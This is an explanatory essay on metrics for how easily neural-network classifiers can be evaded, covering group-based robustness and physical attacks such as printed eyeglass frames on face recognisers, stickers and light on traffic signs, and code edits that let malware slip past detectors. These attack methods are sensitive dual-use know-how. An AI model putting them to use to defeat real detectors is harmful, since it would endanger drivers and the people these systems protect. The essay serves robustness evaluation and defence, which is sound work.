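# Measuring how easily a neural-network classifier can be evaded by attacks that are practicable and hard to notice

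## What is measured and why the usual robustness figure is not enough

A classifier is a computer program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list: a person's name, a type of traffic sign, "malicious" or "harmless" for a file. Many classifiers are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, the weights. Engineers set the weights by training, which means running the network on examples with known labels and adjusting the weights until its outputs mostly agree with those labels. An evasion attack comes after training. The attacker leaves the weights alone and changes an input so that the classifier mislabels it, and the changed input that the classifier mislabels is an adversarial example. (Tampering with the training data or the weights is a separate kind of attack, known as poisoning.)

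*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), traces the problem of evasion to theoretical work of 1988 and to spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found that an attacker can produce adversarial examples efficiently by using a network's gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel. Researchers later carried out attacks with physical objects. They fooled a sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on road signs, and they printed eyeglass frames that made a face-recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else.

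The aim is to measure how easily someone could evade a particular classifier using things a person can print or wear, without making people nearby suspicious. The standard robustness figure covers less than this.

### The standard definition

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, set out the definition that most of the field works with. Let F be the classifier, x an ordinary input whose correct label is c, D a measure of the distance between two inputs, and ε (epsilon) a threshold. Then x′ is an adversarial example for x if

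F(x) = c, and F(x′) ≠ c, and D(x, x′) ≤ ε.

An attack succeeds when the classifier labels the original correctly but the changed version incorrectly, and the two versions are close. If they didn't have to be close, anyone could swap a photograph of a dog for one of a cat and count the new label as an error. This definition accepts any wrong label, so the attack is untargeted. In a targeted attack, F(x′), the label for the changed version, must equal a specific label the attacker has picked.

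For D, researchers usually take an Lp norm of the difference between the two inputs. For images with n pixel values it is

‖x − x′‖ₚ = ( |x₁ − x′₁|ᵖ + … + |xₙ − x′ₙ|ᵖ )^(1/p).

L2 is the Euclidean length of the change. L∞, the limit as p grows, is the largest change to any single value. L0, by convention, counts the values that differ at all. In a grey image of four pixels, each with brightness 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, brightening one pixel to 0.9 gives L0 = 1, L2 = 0.4 and L∞ = 0.4. Brightening all four to 0.6 gives L0 = 4, L2 = √(4 × 0.01) = 0.2 and L∞ = 0.1. An L∞ limit of 0.1 therefore allows only the second change, while an L0 limit of one pixel allows only the first.

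The usual robustness figure for images uses an L∞ limit of ε = 8/255. Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move every value up or down by at most eight steps, about 3% of the range. The evaluator attacks every test image under this limit and reports robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly and the attack makes it mislabel 45 of those 90. Robust accuracy is 45%. The attack success rate is 50% if the denominator is those 90 images and 45% if it is all 100, so a success rate is hard to interpret without its denominator.

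The number also depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the classifier, including its weights. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, and gray-box cases lie in between. Black-box attacks are still feasible. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and an attacker can also compute the attack on a substitute network and then use it on the real one. Evaluators tend to assume white-box access because they want to measure the worst case.

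The distance limit is a proxy for whether a human observer would notice the attack. Sharif and colleagues give the example of a person who wears a disguise at an airport. A guard who recognises the disguise can stop the person whatever the classifier returned. Most research has therefore looked at imperceptible changes, where a person cannot tell the changed input from the original. Every imperceptible change is also inconspicuous, meaning that people who see the input do not suspect an attack, but an inconspicuous change can be visible. Objects that an attacker can print and wear, such as patterned eyeglass frames, can be inconspicuous even though they are in plain view.

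### The project that asked for a metric

SoS-VO's *Securing Safety-Critical Machine Learning Algorithms* is the abstract of a project by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina, which the US National Security Agency sponsored. The project aimed both to develop "predictive metrics" for how far someone can evade a neural-network image classifier through practically realisable and inconspicuous attacks, and to build defences. The abstract does not define "predictive", but it most naturally means that a score computed beforehand could be used to forecast how a classifier will fare against a real attacker.

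Lujo Bauer led the project with Matt Fredrikson and Michael Reiter, and their progress reports run from 2018 into 2023. Their July 2018 report, *Securing Safety-Critical Machine Learning Algorithms* (Bauer, Fredrikson and Reiter, 2018), classed the Lp-norm paper as primarily a contribution to security metrics. The paper showed that closeness in an Lp norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike to people, and the researchers wanted to steer the field away from definitions of robustness based on Lp norms.

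A year later, under the same title, Bauer, Fredrikson and Reiter (2019) reported a framework for building attacks that obey several constraints at once, including constraints that nobody can specify formally. Inconspicuousness is one such constraint, since no formula defines what looks like an ordinary pair of glasses. Bauer and colleagues (October 2019) then turned to malware. Almost any small change to a program file is likely to break the program, whereas an image remains valid after a slight change to one pixel. They therefore used existing techniques for randomising a program's code to show how an attacker could alter a malicious file to evade a detector.

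The later reports cover how to find attacks and how to defend against them. Bauer, Fredrikson and Reiter (2022) described Constrained Gradient Descent, which lets the search temporarily exceed the ε limit. It found more adversarial examples than the best earlier attacks. Bauer, Fredrikson and Reiter (2023) trained malware detectors on adversarial examples and, in the best case, cut one attack's success rate from 90% to 5%.

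These publications supply parts of a predictive metric in the abstract's sense, but none supplies a complete one. The parts are a reason to distrust the usual distance, a way to impose constraints that have no formula, an account of what "practicable" means for files, and a stronger search. To compare measurements, an evaluator needs a common form that combines these parts.

### A general form for the metric

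*Group-based Robustness* (Lin, Lucas, Bauer, Reiter and colleagues, 2023) comes close to providing it. The paper defines success through a cryptography-style experiment. A procedure draws some inputs, and the attacker returns changed versions. The attacker wins if every changed version passes a yes-or-no test of closeness and the resulting mistakes are on a list fixed beforehand. Robustness is the probability that the attacker loses.

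For physical attacks this needs two adjustments. What an attacker can do and what people notice are separate facts, so the single closeness test has to become two tests. And a camera meets a real object from many distances and in changing light, so success has to be a matter of degree. The vulnerability V of a classifier F is then

V = average over inputs x of [ max over a of Pr( F(t(a(x))) ∈ G(x) ) ].

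The feasible set A(x) contains every change a that the attacker could carry out in practice on x and that passes a noticing test N. t is a viewing condition drawn at random from a stated range of distances, angles, light and cameras, and t(a(x)) is what the classifier receives. G(x) is the set of labels that the attacker wants for x. For each input, the measure uses the change most likely to produce a wanted label across the viewing conditions, among those the attacker can make without people noticing. It then averages that probability over inputs.

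In a hypothetical example, an attacker wants a classifier to misread two road signs. For the first sign, the attacker has three sticker layouts, which succeed from 30%, 60% and 90% of viewing positions. Passers-by would report the 90% layout, so the best remaining layout succeeds from 60%. For the second sign, the best unnoticed layout succeeds from 20%. V is the average of 60% and 20%, which is 40%. An evaluator who found only the 30% layout for the first sign would have reported V as 25%.

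So an evaluator makes five choices: the goal, the feasible set, the noticing test, the viewing conditions, and the strength of the search. The last is easy to overlook, because the formula simply contains a maximum. Nobody can try every possible change to an input, and what the evaluator reports is the best change that some search happened to find. Sampling error aside, the reported V can be too low and cannot be too high. (For some feasible sets a mathematical proof can take the place of the search.)

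Other proposals fit the same framework. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (Borji, 2022) drops the distance limit and counts any change that makes the classifier err without changing the true label, so rotation, scaling and blur can count. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon divides an algorithm's utility after a given manipulation by its utility before. If utility is accuracy, the classifier that fell from 90 correct images to 45 scores 0.5.

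| Measure | Goal | Feasible set | Noticing test | Viewing conditions | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under L∞ ≤ 8/255 | Any wrong label | Any pixel values, each up to 8 steps away | The same 8 steps | One: the exact file | A standard attack, usually white-box |
| Borji's wider definition | Any wrong label | Any change that keeps the true label | None | Not specified | Not specified |
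| Lin and colleagues | Any listed set of mistakes | One closeness test | The same closeness test | No separate term | White-box attacks |
| Software Engineering Institute ratio | Any loss of utility | One given manipulation | None | Only if the manipulation includes them | None |

### What the 8/255 figure fixes by convention

With the settings in the table's first row the general form shrinks to the familiar number. There is one viewing condition, so for an ordinary classifier the probability is either 0 or 1, and V becomes the share of images for which a wrong label lies within reach. Robust accuracy is 1 − V. (Images that the classifier had wrong from the start count towards V, since the attacker may also change nothing.)

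A single number, ε, is used both to limit what the attacker can do and to set the threshold for what people would notice. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) says the norm serves either as a surrogate for human perception or as a somewhat arbitrary limit on the attacker's capabilities. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) traces the use of L∞ to a mostly unrelated argument, that digital devices round their measurements and so are insensitive to changes below a certain size. The paper calls this a "reasonable but arbitrary choice".

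The limit allows changes that a physical attacker cannot make and rules out changes that one can. Someone wearing printed glasses cannot shift the pixels of the wall behind them by even one step, but can turn the pixels over the frames from black to yellow, a change of far more than eight steps. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, examined deployed systems with millions of users and likewise concluded that most relevant attackers cannot make small changes to the pixels a classifier receives, and are not restricted to small changes either. Real attackers can also use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, with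 no sign of the optimisation methods on which the usual figure is based.

Researchers disagree about whether the metric should include people's suspicion. Borji argues that nobody can police every input to a system that runs at scale, and that an attacker can wait until no one is watching. Evtimov and colleagues cite an earlier survey of threat models that found no realistic scenario in which an attack must be imperceptible, and they say their own experience confirms this. These are good arguments against requiring imperceptibility, but weaker ones against requiring inconspicuousness, at least where guards, drivers or bank staff are present and can act on what they see. For an unattended system, the evaluator can treat every change as passing the noticing test and state that they have done so.

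The remaining conventions matter too. Counting any wrong label treats a 50 km/h sign misread as 60 the same as one misread as a stop sign, though an attacker who wants cars to brake suddenly cares only about the second. Group-based robustness addresses this. Testing the exact file ignores the effects of the camera. When Evtimov and colleagues ran physical attacks on video, the classifier's output was close to the attacker's goal in some frames and far from it in others. Such an attack would affect a door that opens on one matching frame very differently from a car that combines its readings over several seconds. The figure also depends on how strong the search for a successful attack is. Vassilev and colleagues describe a long series of defences that looked strong against weak attacks and failed against better ones.

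The conventions behind the usual figure let laboratories compare results, and the algorithms for attacking within an Lp limit are well studied, as even Evtimov and colleagues grant. But the available evidence gives little reason to think that classifiers that do well under the 8/255 limit also do well against glasses and stickers. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) points out that networks hardened against L∞ changes still fail on small rotations and shifts of the image. The Carnegie Mellon team met a related difficulty when it tried to remove from a network the internal features on which attacks depend. According to SoS-VO's *Spotlight on Lablet Research #16*, written while the experiments were still under way, this seemed possible for norm-bounded attacks, but physical attacks may rely on other features that the team could not remove without badly hurting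 the network's ordinary performance.

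## Choosing which misclassifications count

The evaluator has to choose G(x), the set of labels that the attacker wants, before running any attack. G(x) contains every wrong label for an untargeted attack and only one for a targeted attack. For a group-based attack, which falls between these extremes, G(x) contains all the wrong labels that would help the attacker, and the evaluator tests only the inputs that the attacker has a reason to change.

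### Any error, one error, or a list

Evaluations still use both untargeted and targeted goals. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) computes attack success as either the share of all test inputs that receive any wrong label or the share that receive the chosen one. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) points out that the targeted version is more practical for evaluators with limited resources, because they don't have to rule out every other label.

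Many real attackers have goals that are neither untargeted nor aimed at a single label. Lin and colleagues imagine a face-recognition system with 50 students and 10 instructors enrolled, where only instructors may see the unreleased answers to an assignment. The system can confuse one person with another in 60 × 59 = 3,540 ways, but a student gains access to the answers only in the 500 cases where the system recognises a student as an instructor. An evaluation of untargeted attacks counts all 3,540, including cases where a student passes for another student and gains no access. If the evaluation instead targets one instructor, it misses a student who could pass for any of the other nine. Evaluators also often choose the target label at random, so many of their attempts aim at a label that no attacker would want.

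In an invented example, the choice of goal changes which classifier looks easier to evade. An attacker wants cars to brake suddenly, and an evaluator attacks two classifiers on the same 100 speed-limit signs. Classifier A mislabels 70 signs, but mostly as neighbouring limits, such as 70 km/h for 80. The attacker can get a label that would make a car brake hard for only 12 signs, and can get "stop" for 10 of those. Classifier B mislabels 50 signs, but the attacker can get a braking label for 30 of them and "stop" for 10.

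| What counts as success | Signs lost by A | Signs lost by B | Robustness of A | Robustness of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 70 | 50 | 30% | 50% |
| The label "stop" | 10 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| Any label that makes a car brake hard | 12 | 30 | 88% | 70% |

B is better on untargeted robustness, the two tie on targeted robustness, and A is better on group-based robustness, which is the relevant measure for this attacker.

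Within each column, group-based robustness must be at least as high as untargeted robustness, provided the inputs are the same and the search misses nothing, because every listed error is also an error. Under the same conditions, it can't be higher than targeted robustness for any single label on the list, because every error to that label is a listed error. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves a matching result for the size of change that an input can provably withstand, which is at least as large when only the harmful labels count. A classifier with 95% untargeted robustness on speed-limit signs therefore has at least 95% group-based robustness on them, whatever the list contains. The list matters when untargeted robustness is low, as it usually is, because the order within a column doesn't determine how two classifiers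 compare.

### The experiment that defines group-based robustness

The experiment by Lin and colleagues uses the true classes of the inputs, the classifier F under attack, a closeness predicate Π, and a set 𝓘 of winning relations. Each relation is a set of pairs (s, t), where each pair means that an input of true class s received the label t.

1. An instance generator draws a set X of inputs. Usually X holds one input, but it can hold several.
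2. The adversary receives X and returns pairs (x, x′), where x comes from X and x′ is a changed version of it. The adversary has white-box access to F and also knows the generator, the predicate and the winning relations.
3. For each pair, the experiment notes the true class of x and the label that F gives to x′. Together these notes form the achieved relation.
4. The predicate Π checks each pair and returns 1 if x′ is close enough to x.
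5. If every pair passes Π and the achieved relation is one of the relations in 𝓘, the experiment returns 1 and the adversary has won. Otherwise it returns 0.

Group-based robustness is the probability that the experiment returns 0, over the random choices of the generator, the classifier and the adversary. Because the adversary is one of the parameters, any measured value is specific to the attack used. Mistakes the classifier makes without an attack also count, as they do in V, if they are on the list. Step 3 uses the true class of the original x and does not check the true class of x′, so only Π prevents the adversary from swapping in a real stop sign.

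The older metrics are special cases, with one input at a time and one pair in each winning relation. Write Y for the set of all classes. Then

untargeted: 𝓘 = { {(s, t)} : s ∈ Y, t ∈ Y, t ≠ s },

targeted: 𝓘 = { {(s, tₛ)} : s ∈ Y }, with one chosen wrong label tₛ for each class s.

A data set with 43 types of traffic sign has 43 × 42 = 1,806 winning relations in the untargeted case and 43 in the targeted case. The braking attacker lies somewhere between these:

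group-based: 𝓘 = { {(s, t)} : s ∈ S, t ∈ Tₛ }.

S contains the signs that set or end a speed limit. For each sign s in S, Lin and colleagues include in Tₛ any sign that requires an immediate stop (stop, no entry, no vehicles) and any speed limit of at most half the real one. A 20 km/h sign therefore has three dangerous labels, while a 120 km/h sign has seven because limits of 20, 30, 50 and 60 km/h also count. In the general form, G(x) is Tₛ for an input x of class s.

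The general form does not cover every goal. Lin and colleagues describe a bank vault that opens only when a face-recognition system identifies three different members of staff. A group of burglars wins if the system identifies them as any three different employees. A winning relation then contains several pairs, for instance {(burglar 1, employee 4), (burglar 3, employee 2), (burglar 5, employee 1)}, and X has to contain photographs of several burglars.

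An average over single inputs can't measure this. Suppose all five burglars can pass only for the same cashier with one recognition system, but each can pass for a different employee with another. The attack success rate per burglar is 100% with both systems, but the vault opens only with the second. The evaluator therefore has to draw groups of burglars and report the share of groups that get in. The goal also has to include the vault's rules, such as whether one burglar may pose as several employees in turn, or whether one of the three employees must be a manager.

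### What the measurements found

Lin and colleagues tested the braking attack on GTSRB, a German data set with 43 types of sign. They used two norms, with limits of 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2. The paper counts six network architectures, though it names only five. For each combination of architecture and norm they trained 100 networks on adversarial examples, using the same data in the same order, so that the networks differed only in their random initial weights. To measure group-based robustness they ran a separate targeted attack for every label on a sign's list, and counted the sign as lost if any of these succeeded. (They also designed loss functions that do nearly as well in a single run.)

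In most combinations, the 100 networks differed more in group-based robustness than in accuracy, untargeted robustness or targeted robustness. Networks with almost identical scores on the older metrics could have very different group-based robustness. Group-based robustness correlated only weakly with each older metric. According to the text, every coefficient was between −0.4 and 0.4, but the caption of the figure that plots them gives this range only for most combinations.

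Each of these correlations compares 100 networks that share an architecture and a training recipe, and therefore score similarly on the older metrics. Among such similar networks, untargeted robustness is a poor guide to which one best resists the braking attack, which is useful to know when choosing between them. But the correlations don't show that the metrics are unrelated in general. White-box attacks succeed almost every time on networks with no special training, whatever the attacker's goal, so if the sample had mixed hardened and ordinary networks, the metrics would probably have risen and fallen together.

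The tests on faces used PubFig, a set of photographs of 60 public figures, with about 128 images of each. One network had extra training on faces partly covered by a rectangle whose pattern was computed to cause errors. Lin and colleagues attacked it with changes that stayed inside the outline of a pair of eyeglass frames. The training raised untargeted robustness to 45.43%, from 9.14% for an ordinary network, and lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs only slightly (98.25% against 99.80%). The attack still obtained a wrong name for more than half of the photographs, but the robustness figure does not measure how often that name belonged to someone with access privileges.

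The team randomly drew groups of attackers and victims from the 60 people. They tried 15 combinations of group sizes, with 10 to 50 people in each group, and made five random draws for each combination. Group-based robustness varied widely across the 75 draws, and the older metrics' single figures sometimes fell outside its range.

The vault scenario gave the clearest results. In each of four random draws, five people played burglars and five others played staff, and the burglars had to pass for three different employees. The network with patch training kept the vault shut in 25%, 27%, 84% and 73% of attempts, although only the people differed between draws. When each burglar could impersonate at most one employee, the figures rose to 38%, 72%, 91% and 95%.

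The evidence for larger populations is more indirect. The team could neither find nor train a good hardened face recogniser for more than 60 people, so they used the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, in place of 1,000 people. Two hardened ImageNet networks again gave a wide range of group-based results. This supports the point about lists, but it doesn't show how secure a recogniser of 1,000 faces would be, since objects differ from one another in ways that faces do not. The same spread appeared with a text network that graded comments on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. It was tested against four attackers, one of whom wanted positive comments to lose their positive grade. It had no special training against attacks, and its ordinary accuracy was only 55.8%.

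The full experiments took several months on GPUs, so the team did not apply for the conference's "Reproduced" badge. The code is public as *Official Code Repository for the NDSS'24 Paper* (2023), with a reduced version that runs on a laptop in under two hours.

### Who writes the list, and how much depends on it

Earlier papers had considered goals beyond the two older ones, though Lin and colleagues wrote that they knew of no attack with such a goal and could find no defence designed for one. In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Evans (2018) let the evaluator mark each possible confusion as harmful or harmless in a table, and trained networks to resist the harmful ones. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) sorts labels into coarse classes and counts an error only when it crosses between coarse classes. Lin and colleagues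 mainly add the general definition, which includes goals such as the vault that need several inputs at once.

This older work also helps explain why the list has so much influence. Some confusions are far easier to cause than others, and similarity between the classes seems to be a large part of the reason. Zhang and Evans hardened a network that reads handwritten digits and measured how often they could not prove it safe for each pair of digits. The share was 0.26% for turning a 1 into a 9 and about 10% for turning a 9 into a 4. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) reports the same pattern for a hardened network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. An untargeted attack on the four vehicle classes hardly ever produced the label of any of the six animal classes. Under that attack, the network would get a nearly perfect score on a list of vehicle-to-animal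 errors, but not on a list of vehicle-to-vehicle errors.

Someone has to decide which misclassifications are harmful, and should do so before seeing any results. Safety engineers use failure mode and effects analysis for this, and Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) apply it to traffic signs in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*. They list the ways in which recognition can fail, work out what each failure would make the car do, and multiply the failure's probability by its severity to get a risk score. They argue that reading a speed limit of 20 as 70 is dangerous, while mistaking a school crossing for a cycle crossing matters much less because both signs mean the driver should watch out. They then count high-severity errors under attack as well as measuring accuracy.

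The severity ratings from this routine can still be used for deliberate attacks. The probability of a failure in ordinary driving is little help in estimating how likely it is under attack, because an attacker looks for the failure and causes it on purpose.

Careful evaluators can still choose different lists. Gao and colleagues worry about attacks that make cars speed up, and Lin and colleagues about attacks that make them brake, although both use the same German signs. Reading 60 as 120 is a serious failure in the first analysis and doesn't count in the second. In the invented example above, suppose the evaluator adds speeding errors to the list, and attacks can cause them on another 40 signs for classifier A and another 5 for classifier B. A now fails on 52 signs and B on 35, so group-based robustness falls to 48% for A and 65% for B, and the ranking reverses again. Both lists are valid,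 since they describe different attackers. But a group-based score means very little without its list, and an evaluator who is unsure about the attacker's aims would do better to report scores for several lists, with untargeted robustness as the lower bound.

A list also gives every confusion on it the same weight, so a speed limit of 120 misread as 60 counts as much as one misread as a stop sign. Zhang and Evans allow for degrees of harm by giving each confusion a cost. For a forger who alters the digits on a cheque, they set the cost of turning digit i into a larger digit j at (j − i)², so that 1 into 2 costs 1 and 1 into 9 costs 64. Training with these costs cut the average cost per digit from 2.245 to 0.947. For each input, their average includes the sum of the costs of every label they cannot rule out. That probably overstates the damage, because a forger who could turn a 1 into either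 an 8 or a 9 would gain 64 by choosing the 9, not 49 + 64 = 113 for both. Taking the largest reachable cost would be closer to what the forger gains. Xin and colleagues (2025) apply costs to photographs of skin lesions, and assign ten times the cost to calling a malignant lesion benign as to the reverse. Costs are harder to justify than a list, because the evaluator has to defend a number for each confusion instead of a yes or a no.

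A classifier optimised for this metric can score well by never outputting the target class. One that never outputs "stop" would do very well against an attacker who wants cars to stop, but a car using it would drive past every real stop sign. To guard against this, Lin and colleagues ask that a defence also keep its average accuracy and its accuracy on unaltered inputs from the target classes. When they trained networks against a particular list, they allowed harmless mistakes, such as a bank's system taking one burglar for another. In the first of the four vault draws, this gave 89% robustness, against 31% for an equal amount of the older training. Accuracy on photographs of the staff was 92%, against 97% for the older training, though with only 38 such photographs the difference is about two pictures. The gain applies to that one list of burglars and staff, so a bank that hires new people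 or faces other burglars would have to measure again.

Most of these experiments paired a realistic goal with unrealistic changes. On traffic signs and ImageNet, the adversary made small pixel changes under an Lp limit. Gao and colleagues also used standard digital attacks of this kind. The face experiments came closer to what a person could do, because the changes stayed inside the eyeglass frames, but those frames existed only in image files. An evaluator who switches to stickers can keep the list and the structure of the experiment but needs a new Π and a matching attack, and the ranking of two classifiers may change.

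## Describing what an attacker can change in practice

Once the goal is fixed, the evaluator has to describe the feasible set A(x), the changes that an attacker could carry out on an input x. V is based on the most successful change in this set, so enlarging the set can raise V but never lower it. If the set includes changes nobody could make, V overstates vulnerability, and an evaluator may reject a sound classifier or engineers may give up accuracy to stop attacks that cannot happen. V understates vulnerability when the set omits changes that a real attacker would use. The usual limit of 8/255 per pixel has both problems for an attacker who wears printed glasses, because it allows small changes across the whole image, which glasses cannot make, and excludes the large changes they can make to the pixels they cover.

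Even a small set of changes gives a valid lower limit on V if every change in it is certainly practicable. An upper limit requires a set that contains everything the attacker could do, as well as a proof or an exhaustive search.

### Printed eyeglass frames

Sharif (2019), in *Practical Inference-Time Attacks Against Machine-Learning Systems and a Defense Against Them*, works out a feasible set for an attacker who wears printed eyeglass frames. A wider set, in which any pixel on the face could change, was unrealistic. Those attacks succeeded every time against a network that recognises 2,622 celebrities, with an average change of 1.7 per pixel, but printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, more than ten times the change.

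The main constraint is therefore location. The attacker may change only the pixels that the frames cover, but by any amount. The frames cover about 6.5% of the image, or some 3,300 of its 50,176 pixels. Even with this restriction, attackers working on image files avoided recognition in every attempt on three networks. They passed for a randomly chosen person in 91.67% of attempts on the celebrity network and in every attempt on two smaller ones.

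Two scores then favour patterns that a printer and a camera can reproduce. Total variation measures how abruptly the change varies from one pixel to the next. Write r for the change and r(i, j) for its value at row i and column j. Then

TV(r) = Σ √( [r(i, j) − r(i+1, j)]² + [r(i, j) − r(i, j+1)]² ),

where the sum runs over all pixels. The square brackets hold the differences from the pixel below and from the pixel to the right, and a missing neighbour at the edge counts as no difference. On a patch of four pixels, a uniform change has TV = 0 however large it is. Changing only the two right-hand pixels by 1 gives TV = 2, and changing two diagonally opposite pixels by 1 gives about 3.4.

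The non-printability score measures how far a colour is from those the printer can produce:

NPS(p̂) = Π |p̂ − p|,

where the product runs over all colours p in a set P. Here p̂ is the colour of one pixel, P is the set of printable colours, and |p̂ − p| is the distance between two colours. If the printer can produce p̂ exactly, one factor is zero and so is the product. Suppose a printer can produce only two greys, with brightness 0.2 and 0.8. A pixel at 0.2 scores 0, a pixel at 0.5 scores 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and a pixel at 1.0 scores 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The score of a pattern is the sum over its pixels. To find P, Sharif printed a palette, photographed it, and reduced at least 10,000 resulting colours to 30 to save computing time. P therefore belongs to one printer and one camera. The score also has no natural unit, because its scale depends on how many colours P contains.

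Keeping the non-printability score low helps only with realisability, since a printable colour can still look garish. Keeping total variation low helps with both realisability and appearance, because cameras are unlikely to capture extreme differences between neighbouring pixels accurately, and natural images mostly consist of smooth patches. Confining the change to the frames also helps with both, because frames are easy to print and glasses are ordinary things to wear. Sharif also requires one pattern to work on many photographs of the wearer, which in the general form is part of the viewing conditions.

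Sharif's method uses the two scores as penalties. It minimises a weighted sum of them and the attack's own objective, so it can return a rougher or less printable pattern if that pattern fools the classifier well enough. V, however, requires a set with a definite boundary. An evaluator can get one by fixing a maximum for each score, or by printing every pattern and counting only what the camera records. Otherwise, attacks on two classifiers may use patterns of different roughness even with the same penalty weights, which makes the attacks' success rates hard to compare.

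Neither score captures what makes glasses look ordinary. A striped frame, for example, has high total variation but may look normal. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues say that such hand-written properties may be insufficient or unnecessary for inconspicuousness, and viewers in their study could tell the earlier patterns from real designs. Their framework, the Carnegie Mellon project's method for constraints nobody can specify formally, replaces the formulas with examples of real frames. One network, the generator, produces frame patterns, and another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator is trained to produce patterns that fool both the discriminator and the face recogniser. The feasible set becomes whatever the generator can produce, so it depends on which real frames the researchers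 collected. A design unlike any of those may be missing even if an attacker could easily buy it.

### Stickers, patches and projected light

Attackers who target traffic signs use other materials. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu et al., 2025) reviews the main kinds, each of which implies a different feasible set.

| Material | What the attacker can vary | What the set leaves out |
|---|---|---|
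| Black and white stickers | Where the pieces go on the sign | Other colours, and anything off the sign |
| Square patch | The pattern inside it, and its position | Other outlines and scattered pieces |
| Ready-made sticker | Position and rotation only | Any new pattern |
| Edge patch | The pattern along the sign's border | The digits or symbol in the middle |
| Projected light | Colour and shape of the light | Darkening the sign |
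| Shadow | Shape and position of the dark area | Brightening the sign or adding colour |

A list of changeable pixels omits an attack's time and cost, which also matter. An attacker has to put a patch on the sign beforehand and leave it there, where road users may notice it. Projected light is temporary and leaves no trace, but it needs equipment and suitable ambient light.

Ji and colleagues object that patches usually cover the digits or arrows, where drivers look. They therefore confine their own patch to the edge of the sign, and report success rates of up to 90%. This restriction is about appearance, since anyone who can reach the edge of a sign can also reach the middle. An evaluator who built the restriction into A(x) would miss patches over the digits, which would suit an attacker who expects nobody to be watching. It is cleaner to leave those patches in the feasible set and use the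 noticing test to exclude them where people are present.

An attacker may also be able to choose between materials. If stickers make a classifier misread 40 of 100 signs and projected light makes it misread 30, an attacker who can use either one succeeds on 40 to 70 signs, depending on how many are misread under both. Testing one material therefore gives only a lower limit on this attacker's success rate. *FACESEC*, a framework for evaluating face-recognition systems, at least separates results by the kind of change, such as pixel-level changes or face accessories. The evaluator has to specify this along with the attacker's knowledge, the attacker's goal, and whether a change is tailored to one input or must work across several.

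### Changing a file's features and changing the file

A malware detector often works from a summary of a file. For example, DREBIN, which detects malicious Android apps, turns each app into a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether the app asks for a certain permission or contains a certain web address. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes feature-space attacks, which edit this list without producing an app, from problem-space attacks, which edit the app itself and leave the attacker with one that someone could install.

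In symbols, a function φ turns a file z into its feature list x = φ(z). A feature-space attack looks for a change δ that gives x + δ the wanted label. A problem-space attack looks for a sequence of edits T, and the edited file has the features

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η.

The extra term η stands for side-effect features, which change only because the file has to remain valid. For instance, an attacker who adds a call to a system function may also have to add parameters and import other code, which switches on further features. Side effects can help or hurt the attack, and computing them exactly in advance is generally infeasible for software.

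Pierazzi and colleagues require the designer of a problem-space attack to state four things. They do this for their own attack on Android apps and for the eyeglass frames.

| Requirement | Android app | Eyeglass frames |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | Add code from harmless apps, remove nothing | Recolour the frames with printable colours |
| Preserved meaning | The malicious function works as before | Other people still recognise the wearer |
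| Plausibility | The added code comes from real apps, and the result installs and starts | Colours change smoothly, as on real frames |
| Robustness to preprocessing | The change survives tools that remove redundant code | Not robust to specific lighting or camera distance |

In the general form, plausibility belongs to the noticing test and the other three requirements shape the feasible set.

No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so it is difficult to check that an edit has preserved a program's meaning. Pierazzi and colleagues count meaning as preserved if the program passes a chosen set of tests, so the result depends on the tests. An evaluator can instead allow only edits that leave the program's behaviour intact by design. Sharif used such edits on Windows malware, for example replacing an instruction with an equivalent one, and avoided changes to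 file headers, which a defender can strip out before classification. Standard techniques for disguising code did not fool the detectors when Sharif applied them without guidance, so the attack uses an optimisation method to choose the edits. An evaluator who had tried only unguided edits would have concluded that function-preserving edits posed little threat.

Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under constraints that follow from what real files must satisfy. So if a complete search of the feature lists finds no attack on a file, the file cannot be turned into an adversarial example. Finding a feature-space attack doesn't guarantee a problem-space attack, because there may be no working file with the features x + δ. The result of a complete feature-space search can therefore serve as an upper limit on what an attacker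 could do with files, but it is a poor estimate of what an attacker will actually manage.

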